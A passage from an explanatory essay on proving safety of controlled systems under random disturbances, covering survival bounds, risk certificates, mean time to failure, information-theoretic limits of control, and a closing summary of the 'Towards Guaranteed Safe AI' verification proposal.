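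In practice, engineers rely on standards and weather records as much as on mathematics to choose such bounds. The scalar example shows why the choice matters. A designer who assumes disturbances of at most 0.6 can use the entire safe set, with a valid proof that the system will never leave it. If the real disturbances reach 0.9, they can drive that system out of the set in nine steps from the centre, or in one step from the edge.

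## Proofs for random disturbances without a limit

Nobody can name a wind force that gusts will never exceed, but engineers have measured how strong a typical gust is and how much gusts vary. An unbounded model uses these measurements and needs no limit on the force.

The usual model for random disturbances without a limit is Gaussian noise. The sum of many small independent influences approximately follows a bell curve, even if each influence does not, and many real disturbances are sums of this kind. Gaussian noise is also mathematically convenient, because its mean and variance fully describe the curve and it remains Gaussian after passing through a linear system. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* that potentially unbounded errors also arise naturally when sensor data are processed, both in Kalman filters, which estimate a state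 from noisy measurements, and in the methods robots use to map a place while locating themselves in it.

Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024) argue in *Bounding Stochastic Safety* that worst-case methods are also too cautious, because they guard against adversarial disturbances, which are uncommon in practice. A designer who uses probabilities instead can accept a slightly higher risk in return for a much larger usable region, but must give up certainty, as the scalar example shows.

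### Why no controller can hold a bounded set forever

The example was x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with the safe set |x| ≤ 2. Now suppose that w is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, independent from step to step. Let m = 1.2x + u be the next state without a disturbance. With the disturbance, the next state is m + w, which is safe if w is between −2 − m and 2 − m.

This window is four units wide for every m. The bell curve is highest at zero and falls equally on both sides, so the window covers the most probability when m = 0. Shifting it sideways gives up a strip near the middle of the curve and gains an equally wide strip further out, where the curve is lower. For every state and every command, therefore,

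P(next state is unsafe) ≥ P(|w| > 2) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁻⁵.

Call this number p. Because w is independent of the past, the inequality holds at each step regardless of what happened before. The chance of surviving one step is at most 1 − p, the chance of surviving the next is again at most 1 − p, and so on:

P(safe for N steps) ≤ (1 − p)ᴺ.

This gives a probability of staying in the safe set of at most 53 per cent for 10,000 steps and at most 4 per cent for 50,000. If the controller acts ten times a second, those steps take about 17 and 83 minutes. As N grows, the bound falls to zero, so the system will eventually leave the safe set with probability one.

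The proof does not use the limit |u| ≤ 1, so stronger actuators could not improve this bound. They could at best bring m to zero at every step. The risk cannot fall below the bound because the controller must choose its command before it knows w. If it knew each disturbance first, it could cancel part of it and keep the state safe unless |1.2x + w| exceeded 3. The smallest possible risk per step would then be about 2 in a billion instead of 63 in a million.

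Cosner and colleagues use the same argument for the system x⁺ = u + w, where w has a standard deviation of 1 and the safe set is |x| < 1. The best command is always zero, and the risk of leaving the safe set is still more than 30 per cent at each step. In *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) state more generally that a system with unbounded disturbances leaves any bounded set with probability one over an infinite time. This holds for additive Gaussian noise, which Chatterjee and Lygeros (2013) call the standard benchmark case in *Stability and Performance of Stochastic Predictive Control*. The general statement is slightly too broad, because if the disturbance is multiplied by x, for example, a system that starts at zero can stay there forever.

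### Systems that run away and systems that return

A system that leaves the safe set may soon return, or its state may keep growing. To distinguish these cases, control theorists often use the *second moment* of the state, the average of x² over all possible runs. If this average stays below some fixed number forever, the system is *mean-square bounded*.

In the scalar example, the second moment grows without limit under every controller with |u| ≤ 1. The reason is the point of no return at x = 5. Gaussian noise can carry the state from anywhere to 6 or beyond in one step, though with a minute probability. From there, since later disturbances average zero,

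average of next x ≥ 1.2 × (average of x) − 1.

The average distance beyond 5 therefore starts at 1 or more and grows by a factor of at least 1.2 with each step. Its square eventually exceeds any number, even when multiplied by the tiny probability of getting there.

The same is true of linear systems in general. Ramponi states in *On mean square boundedness of stochastic linear systems with bounded controls* that no bounded control policy can keep the second moment finite over time if the noise is unbounded and the system has an eigenvalue outside the unit circle, meaning that some deviation grows on its own. *Mean-square boundedness of stochastic networked control systems with bounded control inputs* (2010) traces an earlier argument for this to Nair and Evans in 2004.

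*Attaining mean square boundedness of a marginally stable stochastic linear system* (2009) explains that the second moment stays finite if deviations shrink on their own and the noise has finite variance. With a growth factor of 0.8 instead of 1.2, for example, the standard deviation of x settles at about 0.83 without any control. The survival bound is unchanged, because its proof did not depend on the growth factor, so this system also leaves the safe set eventually. But it has no point of no return. Even from x = 10, full corrections bring it back to 1.1 in four steps if no further disturbances follow.

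In the borderline case, where the growth factor is exactly 1, the state neither grows nor shrinks by itself, but random disturbances accumulate. Ramponi reports that a suitable controller can then keep the second moment finite under any nonzero limit on its commands, however small. Mishra, Chatterjee and Quevedo (2018), in *Output Feedback Stable Stochastic Predictive Control with Hard Control Constraints*, extend this result to controllers that measure only some of the state variables, using noisy sensors. They also show that an earlier method's need for commands above a certain strength was an artefact of that method.

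### A threshold in continuous time

A hard limit on every command is one way to describe weak actuators. Another is a limit on average effort, which suits a machine with a small battery or a motor that overheats. In continuous time this leads to a sharp threshold. Let the state follow

dx = (ax + u) dt + σ dW,

where a > 0 is the rate at which deviations grow, W is Brownian motion (the continuous-time counterpart of Gaussian noise) and σ is the strength of the noise. Suppose that the average of u² may never exceed q. Write M for the second moment of x. It changes at the rate

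dM/dt = 2aM + 2E[xu] + σ²,

where E stands for the average over all runs. The three terms come from the system's own growth, the controller and the noise. The controller wants E[xu] to be as negative as possible, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it cannot go below −√(qM). Completing the square then gives

dM/dt ≥ 2a(√M − √q/2a)² + σ² − q/2a.

If q < 2aσ², the right-hand side is at least σ² − q/2a, which is positive, so the second moment grows without limit for any starting point and any controller. If q ≥ 2aσ², the rule u = −2ax, starting from zero, keeps M at or below σ²/2a and stays within the permitted effort. In this model, then, the effort limit makes failure unavoidable for a system starting from zero only when the noise σ² exceeds q/2a.

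The rule works because its commands, though modest on average, are occasionally enormous. If every command has a hard limit, there is no such threshold, and any amount of noise makes the second moment diverge, for the same reason as in discrete time.

Some disturbances also grow with the deviation, as when wind pushes harder on a drone that has already tilted. If this part of the noise has strength s times x, the quantity 2a in the threshold becomes 2a + s². If s² is larger than 2|a|, a system that settles by itself in calm conditions (a < 0) can be impossible to stabilise with limited effort.

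### The theorem that promised certainty

In 2020 it seemed that continuous-time controllers could do much better. Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, presented a theorem under which a system affected by Brownian noise stays safe forever with probability one. With h again standing for the safety margin, the controller only has to ensure that

average rate of change of h ≥ −h,

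which is the condition for calm weather with an average in front. Near the edge, where h is close to zero, it demands almost nothing of the actuators. At least five later papers relied on the result.

*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes this theorem, which was Clark's own, with a very simple counterexample. Let x be standard Brownian motion with no control, let the safe set be x ≥ 0, and let h = x. The average rate of change of h is zero, which is greater than −h everywhere inside the safe set, so the condition holds. But x still wanders below zero. If it starts at 1, the chance that it has reached zero is 32 per cent after one unit of time and 92 per cent after a hundred.

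The error was in the proof's induction, which divided time at the moments when h crosses a chosen level and handled the resulting intervals in order. But once Brownian motion touches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often in any interval immediately after, however short, so the dividing points all fall at the same moment and the induction never gets past it.

Clark's paper also contained a guarantee based on the reciprocal B = 1/h, which shoots up to infinity at the edge. Its proof used the same induction, but So and colleagues found a different proof and showed that this guarantee is valid. They then translated it into a corrected condition on h. If σ is now the strength of the noise in h, the controller must produce an average drift away from the edge of roughly

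σ²/h

when h is small. With σ = 1, that is 10 at a margin of 0.1 and 1,000 at a margin of 0.001. The required drift has no upper limit.

Unlimited control is not enough either, because it must also increase fast enough near the edge. A drift of σ²/√h becomes infinite at the edge too, but So and colleagues show that the system still reaches the edge with positive probability. With a drift of γσ²/h, the system never reaches the edge if γ is at least one half.

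No motor can deliver unlimited force. A drone with 12 newtons of thrust can produce only a limited drift, so under this model some risk of reaching the edge always remains. The proof also assumes that the controller responds instantly. In discrete time, the survival bound shows that even unlimited force cannot guarantee safety, because the disturbance acts for a whole step before the controller can respond.

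### Bounding the risk over a limited time

Since certainty forever is out of reach, researchers calculate the risk over a fixed number of steps. The standard method uses a function B(x) that is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe state. One can think of it as a danger score. Suppose that under some controller, from every safe state,

E[B(x⁺)] ≤ B(x) + c,

so that the score rises by at most c per step on average. Then the probability of becoming unsafe within N steps is at most B(x₀) + cN, where x₀ is the starting state.

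The proof uses the quantity S = B(x) + c × (number of steps left). At each step, B rises by at most c on average while the other term falls by exactly c, so S does not rise on average. If each run stops when it becomes unsafe or after N steps, the average final S is at most its starting value, B(x₀) + cN. The final S is at least 1 in every run that became unsafe and at least 0 in every other run, so its average is at least the probability of becoming unsafe. That probability is therefore at most B(x₀) + cN.

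In the scalar example, let the controller cancel as much of 1.2x as its limit of 1 allows. The danger score x²/4, which reaches 1 at the edge of the safe set, gives c = 1/16. The bound on the risk from x₀ = 0 is then N/16, which reaches 100 per cent after 16 steps. The score (x/2)⁸ gives a much tighter bound because it is tiny near the centre and rises steeply towards the edge. It reduces c to 0.0016, so the risk over 100 steps is at most 16 per cent. By the survival bound, no controller can bring this risk below 0.63 per cent.

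For a machine that operates for a limited time, the diverging second moment is a poor guide to the danger. By step 300, the second moment in this example is more than 10¹⁴ under any controller with the same limit. Yet the danger score shows that at least 52 per cent of runs under the simple controller have never left the safe set by then. The average is so large because of a few extremely unlikely runs.

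Adding the same c at every step is wasteful if the controller pushes the system back towards safety. In their 2023 paper, Cosner and colleagues therefore use a condition that scales with the margin. If h never exceeds M, and the average next margin is at least αh for some α between 0 and 1, then

risk over N steps ≤ 1 − αᴺh(x₀)/M.

They also bound the probability that the margin h falls below some negative level −γ, which extends the idea of input-to-state safety to random disturbances. If h starts at its maximum of 1 and α = 0.99, the probability of leaving the safe set within 100 steps is at most 63 per cent, and the probability of h falling below −1 is at most 39 per cent.

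The same work identifies a mistake a controller can make even with good measurements and a correct model. Many safety filters check the margin at the average next state instead of the average margin. With h = 4 − x² and an average next state of zero, the filter calculates a margin of 4. But noise spreads the next state around zero, so the true average margin is 3.75. For margins that curve downwards like this one, the filter always overestimates the average margin. Cosner and colleagues correct for the difference and demonstrate the resulting controller on a simulated four-legged robot walking along a narrow path.

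### Tighter bounds

The bounds so far use little information about the noise and are often far too pessimistic. Cosner and colleagues improved them in 2024 with Freedman's inequality, a result in probability theory that also uses the variance of the margin. Suppose the margin starts at 5, can never exceed 10 and does not fall on average. The older method gives a risk of at most 50 per cent, however long the system runs. If the margin also has a standard deviation of at most 0.1 at each step, and never lands more than 1 below its expected value, Freedman's inequality gives a risk of at most 0.3 per cent over 100 steps. The second condition excludes Gaussian noise, so the improvement requires a limit on how far the margin can fall below its expected value in one step.

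Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2025) take a different approach in *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube*. They calculate how far a noisy run is likely to stray from the same system's noise-free run. They then shrink the safe set by that distance and check that the noise-free run stays inside what remains. They can do this check with any method for verifying systems without noise.

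The method is useful only if the distance is small. With the traditional calculation, cutting the permitted risk at a single moment from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million makes the distance 100 times as large. Earlier work by the same group reduced that factor to less than 2. But a machine has to be safe at every moment, and adding up the risks of all moments makes the distance larger than necessary over long runs and is impossible in continuous time. The new result covers the whole run at once, and the distance still grows only with the logarithm of the required reliability.

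Mestres and colleagues show that if, from every safe state, the controller keeps the next margin at or above αh with probability at least 1 − δ, the system survives N steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᴺ. This has the same form as the survival bound, but it is a guarantee. To guarantee 99 per cent safety over 1,000 steps, δ must be at most about 1 in 100,000. They tested controllers of this kind in simulation and on a real four-legged robot.

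Someone still has to find a suitable function and a matching controller. In *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization*, Fochesato, Wang and colleagues (2025) find both in one calculation for linear systems. Many earlier methods alternated between improving the function and improving the controller, with no guarantee of converging on an answer. The new calculation is a convex problem, which computers can solve reliably. However, it requires the certified safe region to be an ellipsoid and the controller to be linear, so it may miss better controllers.

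### Mean time to failure

A system that is sure to fail eventually can also be judged by how long it lasts on average. In the scalar example, the survival bound implies that this average is at most 1/p, or about 15,800 steps, under any controller.

Byl and Tedrake (2009) introduced this measure for walking robots in *Metastable Walking Machines*. A good walking machine can repeat the same stride forever on perfectly even ground, but on ground whose slope varies randomly, it may walk for a very long time and then fall. Such a machine isn't stable, but calling it unstable would be misleading, so they borrow the physicists' word *metastable*, which also describes diamonds and magnetic tape.

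Their simplest machine is a wheel without a rim, which rolls down a slope on eight spokes. On a constant slope of 8 degrees it rolls forever at a steady speed. Byl and Tedrake then let the slope vary at each step with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. They divided the possible speeds into 250 values, added one state for "stopped", and calculated the probability Tᵢⱼ of moving from each state i to each state j. If mᵢ is the average number of steps before failure from state i, then

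mᵢ = 1 + Σ Tᵢⱼmⱼ,

where the sum runs over all states except failure. The wheel takes one step, and then has the average remaining life of wherever it lands. Solving these equations gives about 643,600 steps.

The starting speed hardly affects the answer, because its influence roughly halves with every step. Once that influence has faded, the risk of failure per step is nearly constant at 1 in 643,600. At that rate, about 1.5 per cent of wheels fail within 10,000 steps, and half fail within about 446,000, well before the average time to failure.

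The wheel has no controller, but Byl and Tedrake also designed one for a motorised two-legged walker. They chose its commands to maximise the mean time to failure on rough ground, and found that it could last much longer than a controller designed without regard to the randomness. Testing only on flat ground would not reveal such differences. *On the mechanical contribution of head stabilization to passive dynamics* (2020) compares two models of a walker, one of which stabilises its head. Both walk perfectly on flat ground. With any Gaussian variation in the slope, however small, both are certain to fall eventually, and the average number of steps before a fall shows which is more robust. *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion* (2019) applies the same measure to walking controllers learned by trial and error.

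### Real gusts are finite

An engineer may object that these results depend on an unrealistic assumption that disturbances have no limit. The atmosphere contains a finite amount of energy, so gusts can't be infinitely strong, and the far tail of a bell curve doesn't correspond to any real gust.

The premise is correct, but a finite maximum restores certainty only if it is small enough. In the scalar example, no controller can keep the state within any region if disturbances may exceed about 0.83. If we cut off the Gaussian noise at 2, a single push can no longer take the system from the centre to an unsafe state, so p is zero and the survival bound becomes 1, which rules nothing out. But a push of 1.5 followed by one of 1.3 in the same direction still moves the state to 1.5 and then, despite full correction, to 2.1. Such pairs are rare, but over an unlimited time one will occur. Byl and Tedrake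 cut off their slopes in the same way, at about six standard deviations from the average, and every wheel still fails eventually.

A more serious objection is that the assumed tail may have the wrong shape. Engineers usually fit a bell curve to ordinary conditions, where they have plenty of data, and then use it to calculate the probability of extreme ones. The table shows how much that probability depends on the tail's shape when the standard deviation stays at 0.5.

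| Distribution of w | Chance of a push beyond ±2 in one step | Average wait for such a push |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | never occurs |
| Gaussian | 0.0063% | 15,800 steps |
| Laplace (a sharper peak and heavier tails) | 0.35% | 286 steps |
| Worst possible shape | up to 6.25% | 16 steps |

Even a uniformly distributed disturbance can exceed the 0.83 that a controller can withstand, because its limit is 0.87. A heavier tail can be much worse than the table shows. *Attaining mean square boundedness of a marginally stable stochastic linear system* gives the example of Cauchy noise, whose tails are so heavy that the second moment of the state is infinite after a single step.

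If real gusts have heavier tails than the model, the bound overstates the chance of survival, so the claim that no controller can last still holds. But a guarantee that the risk is below some figure may be false.

One response is to assume less about the noise. The danger score x²/4 uses only the noise's mean and variance, so its bound holds for every noise distribution with that mean and variance. The bound is a risk of 1/16 per step, which seemed useless earlier but is exactly the 6.25 per cent in the last row. The score (x/2)⁸ gave a bound 39 times as good, but calculating it required the average of w⁸, which depends mostly on the tail of the distribution.

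Mestres and colleagues offer a condition that also needs only a mean and a variance. For a risk of 1 in 100,000 per step, the average next margin must exceed the required level by about 315 standard deviations. If the noise were known to be Gaussian, 4.3 standard deviations would be enough. They also give conditions that use recorded samples of the disturbance. The guarantees from these conditions hold only with a stated confidence, because the sample may be unrepresentative. Rare events also require large samples. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a gust has a probability below 1 in 100,000, an engineer needs about 300,000 independent measurements with no such gust.

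*Distributionally robust* methods require the guarantee to hold for the worst distribution in a collection that the designer chooses around the best estimate. If the noise in the scalar example is Gaussian but its standard deviation may be anything up to 0.6, the smallest achievable worst-case risk per step is 0.086 per cent, about 14 times the original figure. If the collection includes every distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, the designer should plan for the 6.25 per cent in the table. Fochesato and colleagues include such a collection in their method, so the computer accounts for uncertainty about the noise when it chooses the controller.

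The designer still has to decide how large to make the collection, which poses the same dilemma as choosing a design bound, but for probabilities instead of forces. A collection of shapes for a single gust also still assumes that gusts are independent. In a storm, one strong gust makes another more likely, so the probability of the two pushes that take the system from 0 to 2.1 is much higher than the product of their two small probabilities.

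## How far better decisions can lower the risk

In the scalar example with Gaussian noise, no controller can bring the risk of leaving the safe set below 63 in a million per step. Other machines have a floor of this kind too, though it may be zero. The *lowest achievable risk*, written L, is the probability of reaching a hazardous state that remains under the best possible controller with the same sensors and actuators. If a real controller has risk R, then

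R = L + (R − L).

The term in brackets is the excess caused by imperfect decisions. Better decision logic can reduce this excess to zero but cannot change L.

Suppose an operator loses one drone per 1,000 missions to decision errors, and one per 10,000 to disturbances that exceed the drone's design bounds and that no controller could have survived.

| Decision errors become rarer by a factor of | Accidents per mission | Share due to exceedances |
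|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 9% |
| 10 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 50% |
| 100 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ | 99% |
| Perfect decisions | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% |

Making decisions a hundred times better cuts the total risk to a tenth, and making them perfect after that removes only another 10⁻⁵. This changes where the operator's money is best spent. Stronger rotors that halve the exceedance accidents would lower the total by less than 5 per cent at the start, but by 45 per cent after the hundredfold improvement in software.

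The exceedance share must include only accidents that the best controller would also have had. A crash in the one-second gust counts toward the excess, because full thrust would have prevented it.

Engineers can rarely calculate L exactly, because they would need to know the best controller, but they can bound it. The risk of any particular controller is an upper bound on L, and an argument that covers every controller gives a lower bound. In the scalar example, the danger score and the survival bound place L between 0.63 and 16 per cent over 100 steps. That range is too wide to determine whether preventing the remaining accidents requires better software or stronger hardware.

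Good decisions can also make accidents less severe, which a count of accidents doesn't show. The drone in the long gust hits the wall whatever its controller does, but it hits with 8 joules of energy under full thrust, compared with 56 joules if the controller does nothing. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, survey ways to account for such differences. One is to minimise the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, which gives the most weight to events that the controller cannot fully prevent. Their example is road traffic, where vehicles that can't avoid a collision should limit the acceleration that people feel.

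### What lowers the floor

The floor depends on the machine and its surroundings. In the scalar example with bounded disturbances, raising the control authority from 1 to 1.5 raises the largest disturbance that a controller can withstand forever from 0.83 to 1.25. (It is the authority divided by the growth factor of 1.2.)

With Gaussian noise, the minimum risk per step depends on how many standard deviations fit between the centre of the safe set and its edge. With the edge at 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, four fit. If the edge moves to 2.5, five fit, and the minimum risk falls from 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, about 110 times lower. At ten steps per second, the longest possible average time to failure rises from 26 minutes to two days. Keeping the edge at 2 and reducing the standard deviation to 0.4 lowers the minimum risk by the same amount, because five standard deviations fit in that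 case too.

Widening the safe set lowers the risk only if more states actually become safe. If the drone's operator changes the permitted distance from the wall from half a metre to a quarter, the rotors still break as easily as before. A light cage around the rotors makes some hazardous states harmless because it lets the drone bump into the wall at low speed. A calmer site reduces the noise, and a shorter mission reduces the number of steps at which something can go wrong.

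Stronger actuators let the controller get closer to the minimum risk of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ without changing that minimum. From x = 1.5, a controller with an authority of 1 can bring the average next state only to 0.8, and the chance of leaving the safe set at that step is 0.8 per cent. An authority of 1.5 lowers the average next state to 0.3 and the chance to 0.03 per cent.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

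Researchers have also looked for limits that apply to every regulator, whatever its construction. The best known comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the general study of control in machines and living things. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an encyclopedia entry by Heylighen and Joslyn, gives it as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

V stands for variety, which here means the logarithm of the number of possibilities. D is the disturbance, R the regulator's response and E the outcome. K is the variety that passive buffering absorbs without any response.

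If a regulator has two responses to eight possible gusts, at least one response must serve four or more gusts. If different gusts met with the same response always lead to different outcomes, there must be at least four outcomes. In base-2 logarithms, this minimum is 3 − 1 = 2. A windbreak that makes the two gusts in each of four pairs indistinguishable adds K = 1 and reduces the minimum to two outcomes.

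Heylighen and Joslyn reject the often-quoted stronger version, that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, because it leaves out K. Their example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet finds food and escapes poisons in a complicated environment. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the concept itself "a limited tautology" and warns that engineers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook options for designing effective controllers.

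The scalar example supports him. A controller with only two commands, +1 and −1, can keep the state in the safe set against every disturbance up to 0.6. It pushes towards zero at full strength at every step, which moves the state from the edge at 2 to 1.4 before any disturbance, leaving a margin of 0.6. A controller that can choose any command between −1 and 1 does no better by this criterion, even though the disturbance can take infinitely many values. Ashby's law still holds because the state also takes many values, all of which are safe.

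For the same reason, the law sets no direct limit on accidents. It concerns how much outcomes vary, regardless of whether they are harmless, so a drone that flies into the wall every time has no variety in its outcome. It also concerns the number of available responses, regardless of their strength. A drone with a million thrust settings, none above 12 newtons, has enormous variety but still cannot hold its position against a wind force of 14 newtons. Heylighen and Joslyn advise designers to maximise internal variety because the variety of possible disturbances is unlimited. That advice helps with unfamiliar disturbances, but the drone needs force or buffering to withstand oversized ones.

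### What a bit of information can do

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), measure uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possible states and p is the probability of each. Eight equally likely states have an entropy of three bits, and a state that is certain has none. Let ΔH be the amount by which a controller reduces the entropy of the system. An *open-loop* controller acts without measuring the state, while a *closed-loop* controller measures first. Their main result is

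ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I.

Here ΔH(open) is the largest entropy reduction possible without measurement, and I is the information the controller gains by measuring the state. Each bit of information therefore allows the controller to reduce entropy by at most one additional bit.

Their simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, which a controller can flip or leave alone. Flipping it without looking leaves the odds unchanged, so ΔH(open) is zero. A controller that looks first gains one bit of information and flips the switch only if it is at 1. The switch then always ends at 0, so its entropy has fallen by one bit.

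The bound assumes a probability distribution over starting states, followed by one measurement and one action. It accounts for the available actions through ΔH(open), which can be large even when the controller has no information about the state. A hand brake, for example, brings a car to rest from many different speeds. Other actions spread the states out. In the scalar example, no command changes the growth factor of 1.2, so uncertainty about the state grows by log₂ 1.2, or about 0.26 bits, per step. The argument that Touchette and Lloyd apply to chaotic systems implies that a controller must gain at least that much information per step to stop the uncertainty from growing.

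*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd, also covers noise that enters while the controller acts. It shows that perfect control requires the final state, for a given starting state and command, to be independent of this noise. The scalar example does not meet this condition at all, because even someone who knows x and u exactly is as uncertain about the next state as about w. The survival bound relies on the same fact.

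Entropy measures how widely the possible states are spread, but not where they are. A drone that is certain to end up as wreckage at the foot of the wall has zero entropy in its position, while a drone equally likely to be in any of 1,024 places well clear of the wall has ten bits and is safe. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that control requires more than limiting entropy, although they call the ability to limit it a prerequisite. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to convex cost functions. Unlike entropy, a cost function can reflect how harmful an outcome is.

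### Conditions that nobody measures

The amount of information matters less for safety than whether it concerns the right thing. Peng (2026), in *Measurement-Access Risk Frontiers for Autonomous Scientific Control*, makes this precise for automated laboratories, where a robot may record a spectrum accurately but have no record of a reagent's age. Let T be the value that the action should match, Y everything the controller has recorded before it acts, and a(Y) the action. Then

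E[(T − a(Y))²] ≥ E[(T − E[T | Y])²].

The right-hand side is the variation in T that remains when Y is fixed. The best controller reaches this limit by choosing the average of T given Y, and no controller can get below it, however much computation it uses.

In Peng's smallest example, the controller measures a number x perfectly. The right action is x under one hidden condition and −x under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. The best action without knowing the condition is zero, so the average squared error is as large as if the controller had never measured x. Similarly, the controller in the scalar example had the exact state at its first step but not the direction of the coming push.

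A signal that identifies the hidden condition with probability p reduces the error to 4p(1 − p) times its original value. If the signal is right 80 per cent of the time, 64 per cent of the error remains, compared with 4 per cent if it is right 99 per cent of the time. Measuring x again with a second instrument does not reduce the error.

The timing of a decision also matters. Peng simulates a particle on a spring-like tether, with a hidden force that pushes it left or right and switches direction at random. The controller infers the direction from the particle's movement and pushes back. When the force keeps its direction long enough for the particle to settle, the mean squared displacement is 0.13 if the controller has the correct direction and 0.58 if it has no information about it. As the force switches faster, the controller infers the direction too late. A noisy direct measurement of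 the force recovers part of the lost performance, but only if it arrives before the controller acts.

The remedies Peng lists include adding the missing measurement, working more slowly and restricting the conditions in which the system operates. The theorem assumes that the controller knows the correct probabilities. It measures harm by squared error, so it does not give an accident rate. The demonstrations are calculations and simulations of laboratory-style problems. But the theorem does imply that giving the drone's best controller an additional record, such as a weather forecast, can never raise its lowest achievable risk and may lower it considerably.

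### Staying out of the wind

This leads back to the main objection, that a drone that really decided correctly would have foreseen the gust and stayed out of it.

The argument works when the controller has both a forecast and a refuge. A forecast is advance information showing that an exceedance is likely enough to act on. A refuge is a state the machine can still reach in which the disturbance cannot harm it. If the weather service has announced a storm and the drone is still in its case, launching it is a poor decision, and the resulting crash counts toward the excess rather than toward L.

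Even a very short forecast helps, as the example of half a second's warning showed. Suppose again that the drone starts four metres from the wall, with open air behind it, and accelerates away at full thrust until the 14-newton gust arrives. It loses two metres per second of that speed for every second of the gust, and uses full thrust to stop any remaining motion towards the wall afterwards. With a warning of τ seconds, it stays at least half a metre clear of the wall in a gust of T seconds if

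7T²/6 ≤ 3.5 + 14τT.

| Warning | Longest gust without a hazard |
|---|---|
| none | 1.7 seconds |
| 0.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| 0.25 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| 0.5 seconds | 6.5 seconds |
| 1 second | 12.2 seconds |

Extra distance from the wall can replace advance warning of a gust. A drone that hovers 11 metres from the wall can withstand a three-second gust without warning, but it may be too far away to inspect the bricks. In some cases where the wind exceeds the design bounds, warning or extra distance makes safety depend on the drone's decisions, because it can still use either one badly. Neither is enough if the wind keeps pushing with a force of 14 newtons. The drone then has to land or head for the sheltered side of the building while it can still get there.

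Some systems cannot move away from a disturbance even when it is forecast. One is a stormwater reservoir, which Wang and Chapman use as an example of a system with safety concerns. For instance, a reservoir might hold 100 units of water, be 60 per cent full and be able to release 10 units per hour. If a storm brings 100 units in five hours, the reservoir has room for 40 and can release 50 during the storm, so it overflows by 10. With one hour's warning, the operators can prevent this by releasing 10 units before the storm. If the storm brings 160 units, the reservoir overflows even if the operators empty it first, because it can store 100 and release only 50. Early release also uses up water that the operators may want for electricity or irrigation.

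Other systems could retreat to safety but have no warning that they need to. A walking robot, for example, could stand against a wall if it knew that someone was about to shove it from behind. Sometimes the disturbance arrives during the retreat, as when a gust hit Facebook's solar-powered drone Aquila on its approach to landing in 2016. In these cases, the objection depends on information that the controller did not have.

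Most real forecasts fall in between. Suppose a fatal gust occurs on one mission in 10,000. A forecast warns of 90 per cent of these gusts but gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other missions. After a warning, the chance of a fatal gust is only about 0.9 per cent. If the only alternatives are to fly or cancel, cancelling is right if losing a drone costs more than about 110 cancelled missions. An operator who always heeds the warnings cancels about one mission in 100 and reduces these accidents from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ per planned mission. The remaining accidents happen on missions without a warning, when the chance of a fatal gust is about 1 in 99,000 and flying is the right choice.

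If any risk of a crash were reason enough to ground the drone on those days too, it would never take off, because every flight carries some risk. When the mission has any value, the correct decision is sometimes to accept a small risk, and some of those decisions will end in accidents.

The objection does show that L depends on whose decisions we are examining. A crash that the onboard software could not avoid may still result from an error by the company, which had a weather report and could choose the day. An engineer who reports a lowest achievable risk should therefore state whose information and options it takes into account, and from what moment.

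### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Researchers also disagree about how much of the world the designers of AI systems in general can foresee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk systems should provide a quantitative guarantee of safety with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* either proves that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to.

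They argue that testing alone is not enough, because testers can miss serious faults and conditions can change after deployment. They compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a deeper understanding of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison is encouraging, but a bridge makes no decisions. Theory made bridges safer by showing engineers how to build them, so it reduced the kind of risk that remains even when a system decides correctly.

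Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Level 0 has no explicit model, and the assumptions are hidden in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. Levels 2 and 3 use models of cause and effect, which human experts fully audit at level 3. At level 4, someone has proved that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model because the specification holds in every possible world. The drone cannot reach level 5 if the specification requires it to stay half a metre from the wall, because in some possible world a gust is strong enough to push it closer.

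Where a precise prediction is impossible, as with human behaviour, they suggest that the model should list a set of possible behaviours and the verifier should check every one. This is a bounded model. They also allow probabilities, as in an unbounded model. The proposal therefore has the same difficulty as the proofs in control theory, because a behaviour may lie outside the set or the probabilities may be wrong.

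They discuss the objection that the world may be too complex, for instance because of chaotic dynamics, for anyone to build a sufficiently accurate model even in principle. One of their replies is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system provably meets its specification for n steps within the model, then the system meets it in reality with probability at least

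(1 − ε)ⁿ.

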